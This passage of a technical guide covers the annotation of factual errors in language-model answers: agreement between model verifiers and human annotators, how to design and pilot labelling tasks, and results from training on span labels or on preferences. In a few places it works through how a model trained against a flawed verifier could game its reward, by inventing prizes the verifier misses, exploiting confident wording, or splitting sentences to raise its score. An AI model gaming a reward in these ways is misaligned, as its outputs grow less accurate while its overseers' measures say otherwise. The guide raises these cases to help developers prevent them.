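The models also disagreed with people about whether a text contained any error. GPT-4o marked errors in 95% of the data-to-text outputs and the crowdworkers in 71%, so they must have disagreed on at least 24% of outputs. GPT-4o marked errors in 93% of the translations and the professional translators in 34%, so they must have disagreed on at least 59%. Some of GPT-4o's extra marks may be correct, since the translators used ESA, and annotators using ESA missed many planted errors in Kocmi and colleagues' test.

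### Who was wrong when they disagreed

Kasner and colleagues checked a sample of the marks for the data-to-text task, 108 by models (18 from each) and 108 by crowdworkers. They judged 48% of the models' marks and 45% of the crowdworkers' fully correct, and concluded that the two make errors at a similar rate.

The models in that average performed very differently. Almost none of the marks made by DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and Gemini were plainly incorrect. These three are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering.

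| Who made the marks | Correct | Partly correct or wrong category | Incorrect | Undecidable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers (108 marks) | 49 | 21 | 31 | 7 |
| Three reasoning models (54) | 33 | 16 | 2 | 3 |
| Llama, GPT-4o and Claude (54) | 19 | 11 | 24 | 0 |

For a developer who needs to know where an error is but not its type, 91% of the reasoning models' marks were at least partly usable, compared with 65% of the crowdworkers'. The sample is small and drawn equally from all six categories, so half of it concerns style and other faults rather than accuracy. One researcher judged each mark. The check covers only what annotators marked, so it can't show which errors they missed.

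Even where the researchers judged the model marks correct, the crowdworkers had marked only 51% of the same characters, or 24% if the category also had to match. A developer who treated the crowdworkers' marks as the truth would have counted about half of that correctly marked text as false alarms.

Models were also far cheaper than crowdworkers, who cost about $500 per 1,000 outputs, compared with $10.50 for Claude and $3.60 for o3-mini. A crowdworker took 129 seconds per output and o3-mini took 22, even though only the models had to explain each mark. o3-mini was about 140 times cheaper than the crowdworkers per output. The difference was smaller per mark, at about 85 times (0.24 cents against 20 cents), because the crowdworkers made more marks.

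Wei and colleagues ran SAFE, their search-based pipeline described earlier, on about 16,000 facts from biographies that people had labelled for *FActScore*. It gave the same label as the human annotators to 72% of them. The researchers then checked a random sample of 100 disagreements themselves. SAFE was right in 76 cases, the human annotator in 19, and neither in five.

If those 100 cases are typical, SAFE's labels are more accurate than the human ones by about 16 percentage points (28% of the facts, multiplied by the difference between 76% and 19%). But the annotators worked from Wikipedia, while SAFE and the researchers could use the wider web. If Wikipedia omits a true fact, an annotator who calls it unsupported has answered the original question correctly but is counted as wrong in the comparison.

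The researchers rechecked only labels on which SAFE and the annotators disagreed. If all the other labels were right, SAFE is 93% accurate and the annotators 77%. If a tenth of the other labels were wrong, the figures would be 86% and 70%.

### Whole responses and spans on the same data

Niu and colleagues tested GPT-4-turbo on *RAGTruth*, their dataset of answers written from supplied documents. Against the human labels, it scored an F1 of 63.4% for deciding whether a response contained an error and 28.3% for locating the erroneous characters. Its span precision was 18.4%, so more than four fifths of the characters it marked fell outside the annotators' spans. Some of those characters may be there only because the model drew wider boundaries around errors the annotators had also marked.

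For answers written from structured data about restaurants and bars, GPT-4-turbo's whole-response labels did about as well as flagging every response would have. It flagged every response that contained an error, but only 64% of the responses it flagged contained one, and 69% of such responses across the dataset do. Its span marks were more informative. In the question-answering part of the test set, errors make up 5.4% of the characters, while 23.7% of the characters GPT-4-turbo marked were errors, more than four times what marking text at random would give.

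These results are from 2024 and should not be used to judge what models can do now. *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (Yamada and Arase, 2026) reports much better span scores on the question-answering and summary parts of the same dataset. All the 2026 systems in the table were trained on that dataset's human labels.

| System | Span F1, question answering | Span F1, summaries |
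|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo, prompted (2024) | 32.6% | 24.1% |
| Llama-2-13B, trained (2024) | 58.2% | 38.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained (2026) | 39.8% | 47.6% |
| LettuceDetect, trained (2026) | 64.4% | 44.6% |
| Yamada and Arase's detector (2026) | 54.8% | 40.3% |

LettuceDetect, with only 0.4 billion parameters, scores twice as high as GPT-4-turbo on question answering. Training gives it an advantage over a prompted model because it can learn where these annotators start and end their marks. Its gain over the trained model of 2024 is much smaller, at six points. None of the 2026 rows shows how well a current general-purpose model would do with a good prompt.

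If the scores pool all characters, LettuceDetect's precision and recall on question answering imply a kappa of about 0.62, compared with 0.27 for GPT-4-turbo. These kappas can be roughly compared with those for verdicts on whole answers. In *CrossHallu*, Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026) used GPT-4o to decide whether short English and Arabic answers contained an error. A bilingual expert labelled 180 of the answers without seeing GPT-4o's verdicts and agreed with it on 91.1%, with a kappa of 0.82. The newer models in Valjakka and colleagues' test came close to that when judging factual correctness.

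The level of detail explains only part of the difference between 0.62 and 0.82. For the 0.82, GPT-4o and the expert both saw a reference answer, and the responses were short. Alansari and colleagues also chose equal numbers of answers that GPT-4o had passed and failed, which raises kappa. They cite Gwet's AC1, which was also 0.82, as evidence that the score doesn't depend on how common errors are, but the two measures are almost bound to match in a balanced sample. If only 5% of answers were wrong, the same accuracy would give a kappa of about 0.47, assuming GPT-4o misjudged correct and wrong answers at the same rate.

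Whole responses are even harder to judge correctly when they are long. Suppose a verifier wrongly rejects 9% of true claims, independently of one another. It would pass an answer with 15 claims, all true, only 24% of the time (0.91^15). To pass three quarters of such answers, it could wrongly reject no more than about 2% of true claims. A high agreement score on one-sentence answers is therefore weak evidence that the same model can reliably judge answers as long as A.

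### When the human check isn't independent

Alansari and colleagues' expert labelled the answers without seeing the model's verdicts. Human checks of span labels are often weaker. Min, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, trained small detectors to find the wrong tokens in mathematical solutions. Four models supplied the training marks, and GPT-5 and o3 supplied the reference marks for testing.

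Min and colleagues checked the reference marks by showing annotators solutions with the marks already in place. The annotators rated from 1 to 5 whether the marked text was wrong and whether the marks covered the major errors. The average rating was 4.63 for maths and science and 4.55 for code.

People gave the final ratings, but another model, Gemini-3.1-Pro, helped them check their judgments. An annotator who sees a plausible mark and then a second model's argument for it may accept an error they would not have marked alone. An annotator who overlooks an error that GPT-5 also missed will give GPT-5 full credit for completeness. A rating of 4.63 can't be converted into the share of marks that are wrong, which developers need to know. To measure that share, annotators would have to mark a sample from scratch before seeing the models' marks.

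Mathematical solutions can be checked without an annotator because the correct final answer is known. Min and colleagues used this check to discard training solutions that had a wrong final answer but no marked error. Their test set contains solutions with marked errors and solutions with no marks and a correct final answer. It therefore excludes solutions with a wrong final answer if both GPT-5 and o3 missed the error, so the test leaves out the errors that are hardest for models to find. A factual answer such as A has no final result to compare, so a missed error would count as correct text.

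### How two verifiers can agree and both be wrong

Developers often test one verifier by comparing it with another, but agreement rises when two verifiers make the same mistakes. Suppose each gives the wrong verdict on a share $e$ of claims, and the correlation between their errors is $\rho$. Both are wrong on

$$e^2 + \rho\, e(1-e)$$

of the claims, and they agree on

$$1 - 2(1-\rho)\,e(1-e)$$

of them. If $e$ is 10%, each verifier is right 90% of the time in every row of this table:

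| Correlation between errors | Agreement | Both wrong | Share of agreed verdicts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | 1% | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 5.5% | 6.0% |
| 1 | 100% | 10% | 10% |

Errors correlate partly because verifiers share evidence. If the reference article on Ada Renn wrongly gave 1874 as her year of birth, any verifier that relied on it would accept the date in answer A, and so would a careful person. Having each verifier search the web separately helps little if the top results all copied the same article.

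Verifiers that check claims without looking up evidence can make the same errors if they share training data. For example, two models trained on the same web pages may both accept the same wrong year. A verifier trained on another's labels can also reproduce the other's errors. VeriFastScore was trained on VeriScore's labels, so its agreement with VeriScore measures how closely it reproduces those labels, not whether they are correct.

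Running the same verifier several times and averaging the results removes only the errors that vary from run to run. Min and colleagues therefore combined four different models to limit the influence of any one model's biases, and gave more weight to models that agreed better with reference marks on a validation set. This weighting carries over any bias in the reference marks, so it can't correct an error that those marks share with the four models.

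Verifiers that work differently are more likely to make different errors. Yamada and Arase's detector hides each word of an answer and tests whether it can recover the word from the source. In a manual check of 700 words, it misjudged 12 of the 71 words that had no support in the source, but 32 of the 41 that contradicted it. It would therefore be more likely to miss the wrong year in answer A than the invented medal. Chen, Asai and colleagues' verifier looks only for contradictions, so it would be more likely to miss the medal. A developer who used both would be more likely to catch both errors.

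### What training does to a repeated error

A verifier's consistent errors do more harm in training than random ones. Suppose a verifier misses 10% of a model's false claims. If the misses are random, training penalises every kind of false claim nine times out of ten, and the model still learns to avoid it. If the verifier always misses false claims about prizes and catches all others, training never penalises the model for inventing a prize.

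Suppose training then removes nine tenths of the false claims that the verifier can catch. Of 100 original false claims, the ten about prizes that it misses and nine others remain, so the unchanged verifier now misses 53% of false claims instead of 10%. This assumes that the model invents prizes no more often than before, but the model may learn to invent more if longer or more impressive answers earn a higher reward.

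Some of the mistakes Kasner and colleagues found would also distort training. For example, models marked rounded numbers as misleading. A model trained against such a verifier could learn to write that the temperature will be 10.71°C because writing "11°C" sometimes lowers its reward.

Human annotators also repeat errors, and many trust a confident tone too much. But different annotators overlook different things, and the same annotator may catch an error one day that they missed the day before. Developers also usually collect human labels before training, so the model can't try thousands of phrasings until it finds one that annotators accept.

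Human labels lose much of this protection when a developer trains a reward model on them. Random errors partly cancel out across many labels, but the reward model can learn the errors that annotators share. If annotators share a preference for confident wording, the language model can then exploit it as it would a weakness in any other verifier.

A verifier's agreement with human annotators before a model is trained can't show how reliable the verifier will be on the trained model's answers. A developer has to measure agreement again on new answers, and the sample should include claims the verifier passed, because any errors it missed will be among them.

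## Setting up the annotation task

Human labels can train a model or test a verifier, and the annotation task is much the same for both. The order of the steps matters because changing an early decision, such as what counts as an error, late in the process can mean paying annotators to label the same answers twice.

### Evidence and the definition of an error

The cheapest evidence is a fixed document that every annotator reads, but the developer must decide before labelling starts how to treat true claims that the document leaves out. In an example from the *LongEval* instructions, a summary that says apples contain vitamin C is wrong if the source doesn't mention apples, even though the statement is true.

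Recording contradicted and unsupported claims separately is safest, because the two categories can be merged later without further labelling, whereas splitting a combined category means relabelling. Wu and colleagues gave workers a separate option for each and merged them afterwards. Their instructions also said that workers didn't need to check common sense, such as a bicycle having two wheels, but did need to check facts that only people from a particular region would know. Workers were told to use their judgment about which facts counted as common sense.

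Annotators should also record the passage behind each verdict, which takes a little time but makes disagreements easier to diagnose. If two annotators disagree and cite different sources, they aren't working from a fixed set of evidence. If they cite the same passage, the definition of an error is probably unclear.

### Choosing the unit

The training method determines how much detail is worth collecting, but annotators should always give a verdict on every sentence or claim and highlight words only where something is wrong. This takes an extra click for each correct sentence, but without it the developer can't tell which sentences an annotator approved and which they skipped.

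*LongEval* split sentences into clauses at conjunctions and punctuation because whole sentences contained too much information to judge as one unit. Judging single names and numbers would have cost too much on long summaries. Annotators' scores for the same summary had a standard deviation of 7.8 points out of 100 when calculated by averaging clause verdicts, compared with 14.0 when annotators rated the whole summary. This doesn't prove that clauses are easier to judge, because different people gave the two kinds of score and averaging many verdicts smooths out individual mistakes. If annotators keep asking for a "partly wrong" option, the unit is probably too large.

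### Boundary rules

CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues asked annotators to mark the smallest stretch of text that would have to change for the response to match its source. For example, if the source lists a restaurant only as not family-friendly and the response calls it an "adults only restaurant", annotators mark "adults only". If two marks touch, annotators join them.

Wu and colleagues instead limited each mark to one piece of information. They told workers that a mark should usually be split if it needed evidence from several passages. Joined marks work for penalising tokens, but separate marks are better for counting errors or correcting them one at a time.

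The "smallest stretch" rule works well for a wrong value, such as "1874", but is ambiguous for an invented event. Renn won no medal, so replacing a single word can't make the claim true. Adding a rule to mark an invented event's verb and everything that belongs to it would settle this. Mara and Joel would then both mark "1874" and "won the Copley Medal", if both noticed the errors.

Annotators have to remember every rule, so a developer should write only the rules that the training method needs. CH-Wang and colleagues' method lets the rewriting model change text outside the marked span, so exact boundaries matter little there. If a training method does use the exact words marked, and annotators find the same errors but mark different words, the developer should revise the rules.

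### Piloting the instructions

CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues revised their guidelines based on a practice round with 17 annotators. Three annotators then labelled the full dataset under the new guidelines.

A pilot can also show which error categories are worth including. CH-Wang and colleagues had three people mark 100 responses and explain each mark in their own words. The researchers sorted these explanations into 39 reasons for liking or disliking a passage, and gave the list to four new annotators. Using new people is sensible because anyone who helped develop the rules may know things the written instructions leave out.

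The developer should test revised instructions on new answers, since annotators may remember how the researchers resolved the old ones. If the same disagreements come back, clearer wording probably won't help, and the developer should reconsider the unit of annotation or the definition of an error.

The pilot should also measure how long the work takes. *LongEval* estimated this by timing its own researchers, but some freelancers needed half an hour to an hour longer and were paid for the extra time. Hourly pay also removes a reason to rush the slowest cases, which are often claims that the evidence neither confirms nor contradicts.

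### Qualifying annotators

Wu and colleagues chose their 15 workers by hand-grading about 70 submissions to a test with five questions and real model outputs. At the main task's rate of six minutes and $1.65 per output, the 350 test outputs would take 35 hours and cost about $580, an eighth of what they spent on detailed labels for training. This estimate excludes the time the researchers spent reviewing the submissions.

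*LongEval* used a test that is quicker to grade. Nine freelancers judged whether clauses from summaries were true, after the researchers had made half of the clauses false by adding a negation or swapping a name. Six scored at least 85% and were hired. Workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, scored 62%, and guessing would give 50%. They all had the platform's "Master's" qualification and approval ratings of at least 90%, so a platform's ratings can't replace a test.

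A short qualifying test lets in too many weak annotators. Someone who judges 75% of clauses correctly has a 23% chance of scoring 85% or more on a test of 20 clauses, but only about a 5% chance on a test of 60. The test should also include real model errors, which are harder to spot than planted ones, and some answers with no errors, to detect annotators who mark correct text as wrong.

Annotators who pass can still become careless. Wu and colleagues monitored the labels throughout and sent workers feedback, while Zouhar and colleagues planted 12 errors in every 100 translation segments. An annotator's recent work needs review if they start catching fewer planted errors or mark far fewer errors than others do on similar answers.

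### Double-labelling and disputes

A developer can measure agreement between annotators by having only a sample labelled twice. Wu and colleagues double-labelled 300 of their roughly 3,350 examples, which added 9% to the work. Double-labelling every example takes far more work, but it can also improve the labels, depending on how the developer settles disagreements.

CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues settled disputes by a vote, keeping a token as an error if at least two of their three annotators had marked it. Suppose a third annotator, Ines, joins Mara and Joel and marks "1874" and "Copley Medal" in answer A:

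| Words | Mara | Joel | Ines | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "born in" | Marked | – | – | Not an error |
| "1874" | Marked | Marked | Marked | Error |
| "won the" | Marked | – | – | Not an error |
| "Copley Medal" | Marked | – | Marked | Error |

The vote gives a sensible result without any discussion. But if Ines had also missed the false claim about the medal, Mara would have been outvoted and the claim would have gone into training as correct.

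Niu and colleagues added a third review when their two annotators' labels differed considerably. They don't define "considerably", but a developer should, or reviewers will apply different thresholds.

The next table compares several rules on 1,000 claims, of which 50 are false. It assumes that each annotator marks 70% of false claims and 2% of true ones, independently of the others.

| Rule | Judgments needed | False claims marked, of 50 | True claims marked, of 950 |
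|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator | 1,000 | 35 | 19 |
| Any of three annotators | 3,000 | 49 | 56 |
| At least two of three | 3,000 | 39 | 1 |
| Two annotators, a third for disputes | 2,058 | 39 | 1 |
| Two annotators, a reviewer who is always right about disputes | 2,058 | 46 | 0 |

For yes-or-no verdicts, using a third annotator only for disputes gives the same labels as a two-of-three vote with 31% fewer judgments, because a third opinion can't change a verdict on which the first two agree. Voting mainly removes false alarms. It finds only four more errors than a single annotator, so a developer who mostly worries about missed errors should spend the money on a good reviewer. No rule for combining verdicts helps with errors that all the annotators overlook for the same reason.

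The reviewer should see the evidence that both annotators recorded, but not their names. If the reviewer keeps overruling one annotator, that person needs more training. If the reviewer sometimes sides with one annotator and sometimes with the other on the same kind of claim, the instructions need another rule. The developer should keep the original labels to measure agreement.

### Converting marks to training labels

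Under Wu and colleagues' rule, a whole sentence counts as wrong if any part of it is marked as a factual error. Mara marked "born in 1874" and Joel marked "1874", so both count as labelling sentence 1 wrong. They still disagree about sentence 5, because Joel missed the error about the medal.

The conversion also condemns true claims. In answer A, four true claims share a sentence with a false one, and longer sentences make this worse. Suppose the model had joined its first three sentences:

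> Ada Renn was a British chemist, born in Leeds in 1874. She studied at the University of Manchester and graduated in 1899. In 1904 she joined a dye works in Huddersfield, where she ran the testing laboratory.

This sentence contains nine claims, and one wrong year causes all nine to be labelled wrong. With rewards of +0.5 for a correct sentence and −0.5 for a wrong one, the claims earn −0.5 as a single sentence. Split into three sentences, only one of which is wrong, they earn a total of +0.5, so a model could raise its reward by changing its punctuation.

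If each claim is false with probability $p$, independently of the others, a true claim in a sentence of $m$ claims shares that sentence with at least one false claim with probability

$$1-(1-p)^{m-1}$$

At answer A's error rate of 2 in 15, a true claim has a 35% chance of sharing its sentence with a false one if the sentence has four claims, and a 68% chance if it has nine. At an error rate of 1%, these chances fall to 3% and 8%, but a nine-claim sentence labelled as wrong would still contain about eight true claims for every false one.

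Labelling by clause, as *LongEval* does, avoids most of this loss. Splitting answer A at commas and conjunctions gives 11 clauses. The two marks fall in "born in 1874 in Leeds" and "won the Copley Medal", so the only true claim labelled wrong is the one about Leeds. A program can split the answer after annotation, as long as the annotators marked the exact words that were wrong, but it will sometimes split a name that contains "and".

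Some sentences should get no label. Wu and colleagues' workers skipped the facts in text they had marked as irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, so the researchers left out sentences with only those marks when they trained the factuality reward model. A developer should also leave out text after the point where a checker stopped, and any text whose label nobody could settle.

A cleaning rule that suits one type of error can remove valid marks of another. Wu and colleagues discarded marks shorter than five words from the training data for relevance, because most carried little information. The same filter applied to factual errors would have removed both of Mara's marks in answer A. Comparing 50 converted labels with the original marks should reveal this kind of mistake, and should also show whether a sentence has been labelled as wrong because a mark on the previous sentence accidentally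 included its first letter.

### Marking only the worst errors

CH-Wang and colleagues suggest that annotators could mark only the one or two passages they feel most strongly about, or skip the reasons, but have not tested either. Marking fewer errors probably wouldn't save much time in factual work, because marking takes seconds and annotators can't tell which error is worst until they have checked the answer. They may also disagree about which is worst, so that Mara marks only the medal and Joel only the year.

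This kind of labelling suits methods that rewrite marked passages better than sentence rewards, which treat unmarked text as correct.

### Checking a sample of claims

*LongEval* rescored each summary using a random half of its clause verdicts. The summaries ranked much as they did with the full set, with a rank correlation of 0.78 to 0.89. The standard deviation between annotators rose by 30 to 40%, about what we would expect from halving a random sample. Each annotator had a different random half, which gave more accurate scores than assigning everyone the same clauses.

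Checking half the clauses saves less than half the time, because annotators still have to get to know the source. In a separate test on stories of about 5,000 words, the first five clauses of a summary took a median of 116 seconds each, compared with 41 seconds for clauses overall. At those rates, assuming 41 seconds for each clause after the fifth, checking 10 clauses of a 20-clause summary would save about a third of the time. The saving should be closer to half when each claim needs its own search.

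Checking a sample of an answer's claims can't show that the whole answer is free of errors, and *LongEval* warns that sampling may miss problems in summaries with very few errors. Claims that were not checked should stay unlabelled in training data.

The same researchers tried to save time by automatically highlighting the source sentences most relevant to each clause. Annotators took 48 seconds per clause with the highlights and 41 without, and were about equally accurate. The highlights sped up the first few clauses, but annotators still had to search the whole document before calling a clause unsupported.

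### Correcting a model's draft

A model can mark errors in an answer first, and the annotator can then correct its marks. In Zouhar and colleagues' translation experiment, this reduced the time per segment by only about 10%. Annotators spent some of their time moving marks by a few characters, which meant deleting and redrawing them. Zouhar and colleagues suggest telling annotators to leave marks that are roughly right.

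Skipping the segments in which the model found no errors would save more. These made up 24% of the total, and leaving them out changed the order of only one pair of translation systems. But annotators had marked at least one error in 12% of them, or about 3% of all segments. Missing those errors hardly matters for a ranking, but in training data they would all count as correct text, and they are the errors that the model fails to detect. A developer who skips such text should leave it unlabelled and have people check a random sample.

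The other danger is anchoring, in which annotators accept the draft instead of judging for themselves. The evidence from this experiment is mixed.

| Measure | Without a draft | With a draft |
|---|---|---|
| Marks per segment (the draft alone had 1.51) | 0.45 | 1.63 |
| Average score for a translation, out of 100 | 81.8 | 76.7 |
| Correlation between two annotators' scores, calculated from their marks | 0.33 | 0.67 |
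| Planted errors marked | 56% | 71% |
| Share of planted errors that lowered the translation's score | 86% | 76% |

The final number of marks was close to the draft's, and when the draft had a single mark, annotators left it unchanged 62% of the time. They may have accepted false alarms, or the draft may have helped them find real errors they would otherwise have missed. The higher correlation doesn't show which happened, because both annotators started from the same marks. A developer should therefore measure agreement on answers annotated without drafts.

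The planted errors are better evidence, because they were deliberately left unmarked in the draft. Annotators with a draft marked more of them than annotators without one. They also edited as much at the end of the task as at the start, and accepted 73% of the model's marks just after seeing an error it had missed, compared with 84% just before. This suggests that they didn't follow the draft blindly. However, the planted errors were nonsense phrases that any attentive reader would notice. In a fluent biography, a medal the person never won is much easier to miss, especially if the draft has already marked the year and the answer looks checked.

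A developer can test for anchoring by giving annotators a random tenth of the answers without draft marks, and by adding a few false marks to the rest. If annotators keep the false marks, or miss errors with draft marks that they find without them, the drafts aren't worth the small saving. The drafts should also come from a different model than the one being trained. Zouhar and colleagues used GPT-4 for their drafts, and a translation system built on GPT-4 came first in the resulting ranking, which they take as a sign of bias.

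## Training results with human labels

An experiment that compares detailed labels with response-level ones can hold the number of answers, the number of labels or the cost equal, and the choice affects the result. Labelling a six-sentence answer by sentence gives six labels, while comparing two answers gives one preference pair. If both methods get the same number of answers, they produce different numbers of labels, and the costs may differ too. Developers mostly want to know which method gives better training results for the same money, but few experiments test this.

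### The same summaries, with and without spans

Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, ran the cleanest test of what span labels add to whole-summary labels, although they mainly trained error detectors. They used 2,500 one-sentence summaries of BBC articles, 2,000 for training and 500 for testing, in which people had highlighted unsupported words. A summary counted as wrong if any word was highlighted, so both kinds of label came from the same annotators reading the same texts. Collecting only whole-summary labels would have cost nearly as much, since annotators would have skipped only the highlighting.

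The accuracy figures below give equal weight to right and wrong summaries, so guessing scores 50%.

| What the detector judges | Labels it learned from | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The whole summary at once | Verdicts | 65.6% |
| Each pair of linked words | Verdicts | 70.9% |
| Each pair of linked words | Spans | 78.7% |

A grammar parser links pairs of words, such as "won" and "Medal" in answer A. The detector classifies each link as supported or unsupported by the article, and a summary fails if any link is unsupported. With span labels, a link counts as wrong if either of its words is highlighted.

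With only a verdict, the detector has to work out which link is to blame. If the summary is right, every link must be right. If it is wrong, at least one link that doesn't appear in the article must be wrong. For a wrong summary, training maximises

$$\sum_{a \in F} \log p_a + \log\Big(1 - \prod_{a \notin F} p_a\Big)$$

where $p_a$ is the detector's probability that link $a$ is supported, and $F$ is the set of links that also appear in the article. Suppose three links are in doubt and the detector gives each a probability of 0.9. The product is 0.73, and lowering any of the three probabilities would improve the score equally. The detector can only learn from other summaries which kind of link tends to be wrong, whereas a span identifies it directly.

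Judging links instead of whole summaries added 5.3 points, and span labels added another 7.8. The detector trained without span labels still located errors fairly well, with an F1 of 59.1% for finding the wrong words, compared with 65.0% for the detector trained with them. A developer who already has whole-response verdicts can therefore use them to train a detector that roughly locates errors. This should be harder with longer answers, because a six-sentence answer has many more links that could be wrong.

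The labels were much less useful on other material. The best detector scored only 55.9% on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, where models made different kinds of errors. Artificial errors were a poor substitute for human labels on the BBC summaries, where detectors trained on 40,000 or more artificially labelled examples scored between 51% and 54%.

Goyal and Durrett also used their span-trained detector to improve a summarization model. It flagged unsupported words in 50,000 training summaries, and they left those words out of the training loss. Seven people then judged each of 50 new summaries. They called the summaries factual 46.5% of the time, compared with 37.4% after ordinary training and 39.1% after an existing method for noisy data. Goyal and Durrett didn't repeat the experiment with the detector trained on whole-summary verdicts alone, so it isn't clear how much of the gain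 came from using spans.

Leaving out wrong words during training stops a model from imitating them but doesn't teach it to avoid them. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) makes a similar criticism of coding-agent training methods that only change the weight of marked text. It proposes scoring each span with a version of KTO, the good-or-bad loss that FactAlign uses. This raises the probability of spans marked good and lowers that of spans marked bad.

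### The same money for marks and preferences

Wu and colleagues came closest to comparing the two kinds of label at equal cost. They spent about $4,700 on each kind, with the same workers and questions, and collected 2,835 marked outputs and 14,981 preference pairs. The pairs were drawn from four times as many outputs.

They trained reward models on each set, then used reinforcement learning to train T5-large, a small language model from before ChatGPT. The table shows the share of sentences in the test answers that a factuality reward model classified as correct, averaged over three runs.

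| Training | Sentences judged correct |
|---|---|
| 1,000 human-written answers (the starting model) | 74.9% |
| 3,853 human-written answers | 75.6% |
| Starting model, then preferences | 78.1% |
| Starting model, then detailed marks | 81.6% |

Training with detailed marks reduced the share of sentences judged wrong by 6.7 points, and training with preferences reduced it by 3.2 points. Both did better than adding 2,853 human-written answers, even though a person needs about 15 minutes to write an answer and six minutes to mark an output.

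The automatic score is biased towards the model trained on detailed marks, because the factuality reward model that produces the score was also used to train that model. Reinforcement learning tends to raise a model's score from its own reward model, whether or not the answers become more accurate. The workers also marked errors in answers to 200 test questions without relying on the reward model, and they too found fewer factual errors after training on marks than after training on preferences.

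Evidence that people preferred the resulting answers is weaker. On 200 questions, they rated the answers from the model trained on marks better 61 times (30.5%) and worse 49 times (24.5%), with 45% ties. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about three times in ten. The difference in completeness is more convincing. The model trained on marks gave the more complete answer 39 times and the less complete one 19 times, a gap that would arise by chance about 1% of the time.

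#### What else changed

Wu and colleagues trained three reward models, for factual errors, relevance and missing information, on detailed marks, and one on preferences. They could adjust the balance between the three, and that balance mattered more than the type of label.

| Weight on relevance | Sentences judged correct | Average length, relative to the main version |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 76.0% | 76% |
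| 0.3 (main version) | 81.6% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 86.0% | 111% |

With a weight of 0.4, the model trained on marks would have scored below the one trained on preferences. The longer answers copied more text from the supplied passages, which is an easy way to write accurate sentences. A developer should therefore compare models at similar answer lengths, or measure both the number of errors in each answer and the share of sentences that are wrong.

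Some of the gain may also have come from giving rewards after each sentence. Wu and colleagues tested this separately in an experiment on toxic language. An existing detector scored either the whole text once or the change in toxicity after each sentence. The average toxicity of the worst of four outputs fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with one reward at the end, and to 0.081 with a reward after every sentence. Nobody collected new labels for either version, so the extra improvement can't have come from more detailed annotation. However, the two runs used different penalties for drifting from the starting model, which Wu and colleagues chose to keep the text about equally fluent.

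#### Why the reward models' accuracies aren't comparable

The factuality reward model was right about 77.8% of sentences, while the preference reward model picked the answer that workers preferred in 57.2% of pairs. Wu and colleagues take this as support for their view that whole answers are harder to judge. But classifying sentences and ranking answers are different tasks, and guessing has a different success rate in each.

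The factuality model scored 77.8% and the preference model scored 57.2%. Guessing which answer workers preferred would score 50%, so the preference model beat guessing by about 7 points. In the training data, 68% of the sentences had no factual error. If the test sentences had the same mix, a classifier that called every sentence correct would score 68%, and the factuality model beat that by about 10 points. Measured this way, the two models differ by about 3 points, compared with about 21 between their raw scores.

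The preference model also had to predict a judgment that combined accuracy, relevance and completeness. A fairer test would have both models pick the more accurate answer from the same pairs. The factuality model could do this by adding up its sentence scores for each answer and picking the higher total.

The reward model for missing information chose correctly in 70.9% of pairs. This figure isn't directly comparable with 57.2%, because the pairs came from a program that compared each answer with a corrected version, not from workers' preferences. A program applies the same rule every time, so its choices are easier to predict.

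Even the factuality model made many mistakes. Assuming the same share of wrong sentences as in training, its accuracy and its F1 of 67.5% for wrong sentences imply that it flagged about 36 of every 100 sentences, and that about 13 of those 36 were actually correct. More than a third of its penalties would therefore fall on correct sentences. Training with it still reduced the errors that people found, so sentence rewards can help even when the reward model is quite unreliable.

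### What happens when marks lead to rewrites

CH-Wang and colleagues used marks to improve answers, then trained models on pairs of original and revised answers. They compared the models using Elo, a rating calculated from wins and losses, in which a 100-point lead predicts a 64% win rate. Each interval in the table is the 95% range for a model's difference from the best model.

| Training data | Pairs | Elo, human judges | Interval | Elo, model judge | Interval |
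|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 1383 | −305 to −71 | 1355 | −314 to −223 |
| Fully rewritten answers, without pairs | – | 1377 | −310 to −70 | 1353 | −313 to −234 |
| Ordinary preference pairs | 277 | 1465 | −247 to −4 | 1376 | −291 to −207 |
| First edits only | 277 | 1525 | −183 to +52 | 1435 | −232 to −147 |
| Original and full rewrite | 277 | 1612 | −155 to +52 | 1617 | −57 to +31 |
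| Sample of stepwise edits | 277 | 1620 | −120 to +105 | 1602 | −76 to +28 |
| All stepwise edits | 1,303 | 1634 | – | 1629 | – |

The model trained on all stepwise edits scored 169 points higher than the one trained on ordinary pairs, which implies that people would prefer its answers 73% of the time. The interval is wide, from 51% to 81%, because four people made only 263 comparisons on 40 prompts, or about a dozen for each pair of models. The gap was larger in the model judge's 2,898 comparisons.

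Most of these results compare equal numbers of pairs (277), but it isn't clear whether annotation time was also equal. Annotators marked both responses in each comparison, so the 277 marked responses could have come from about 139 comparisons, which would have taken about 18 hours. If each came from a different comparison, the marking would have taken 35 hours. The 277 ordinary pairs would have taken 32 hours, so marking would have taken at most about 3 hours longer.

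#### Separating the marks from the rewriting

The models trained on edits had three other advantages over the one trained on ordinary pairs. They were first fine-tuned on fully rewritten answers, used a different loss, and learned from revised text.

The extra fine-tuning had no benefit on its own, with an Elo of 1377 instead of 1383. It could still have prepared the model to learn more from the pairs that followed. CH-Wang and colleagues tried four losses with every kind of pair and kept the one that did best on separate validation data. The best was DPO for ordinary pairs and a variant called APO-down for all the edits. Choosing the best loss for each method is reasonable for a developer comparing complete methods, but it makes the effect of the labels harder to isolate.

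Rewriting is the most important difference. The preferred answer in an ordinary pair is the better of two attempts, whereas in a rewritten pair the model has improved it after rereading the source document and the annotator's complaints. To measure what the marks contributed, CH-Wang and colleagues would have needed another run in which the model revised its answers without them. If that run had reached an Elo of 1600, most of the benefit would have come from revision itself, which costs almost nothing.

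Comparing first edits with a sample of all edits is more informative about the marks. Both sets had 277 pairs with one edit each, but first edits were always at the earliest marked passage. First edits scored 95 points lower than the sample with human judges and 167 points lower with the model judge, whose intervals for the two don't overlap. Marks later in a response therefore seem worth collecting, which is a reason not to train only on the first error a checker finds. However, the sampled pairs aren't quite equivalent to a single mark at a random place, because many of them start from answers in which the model had already rewritten earlier faults.

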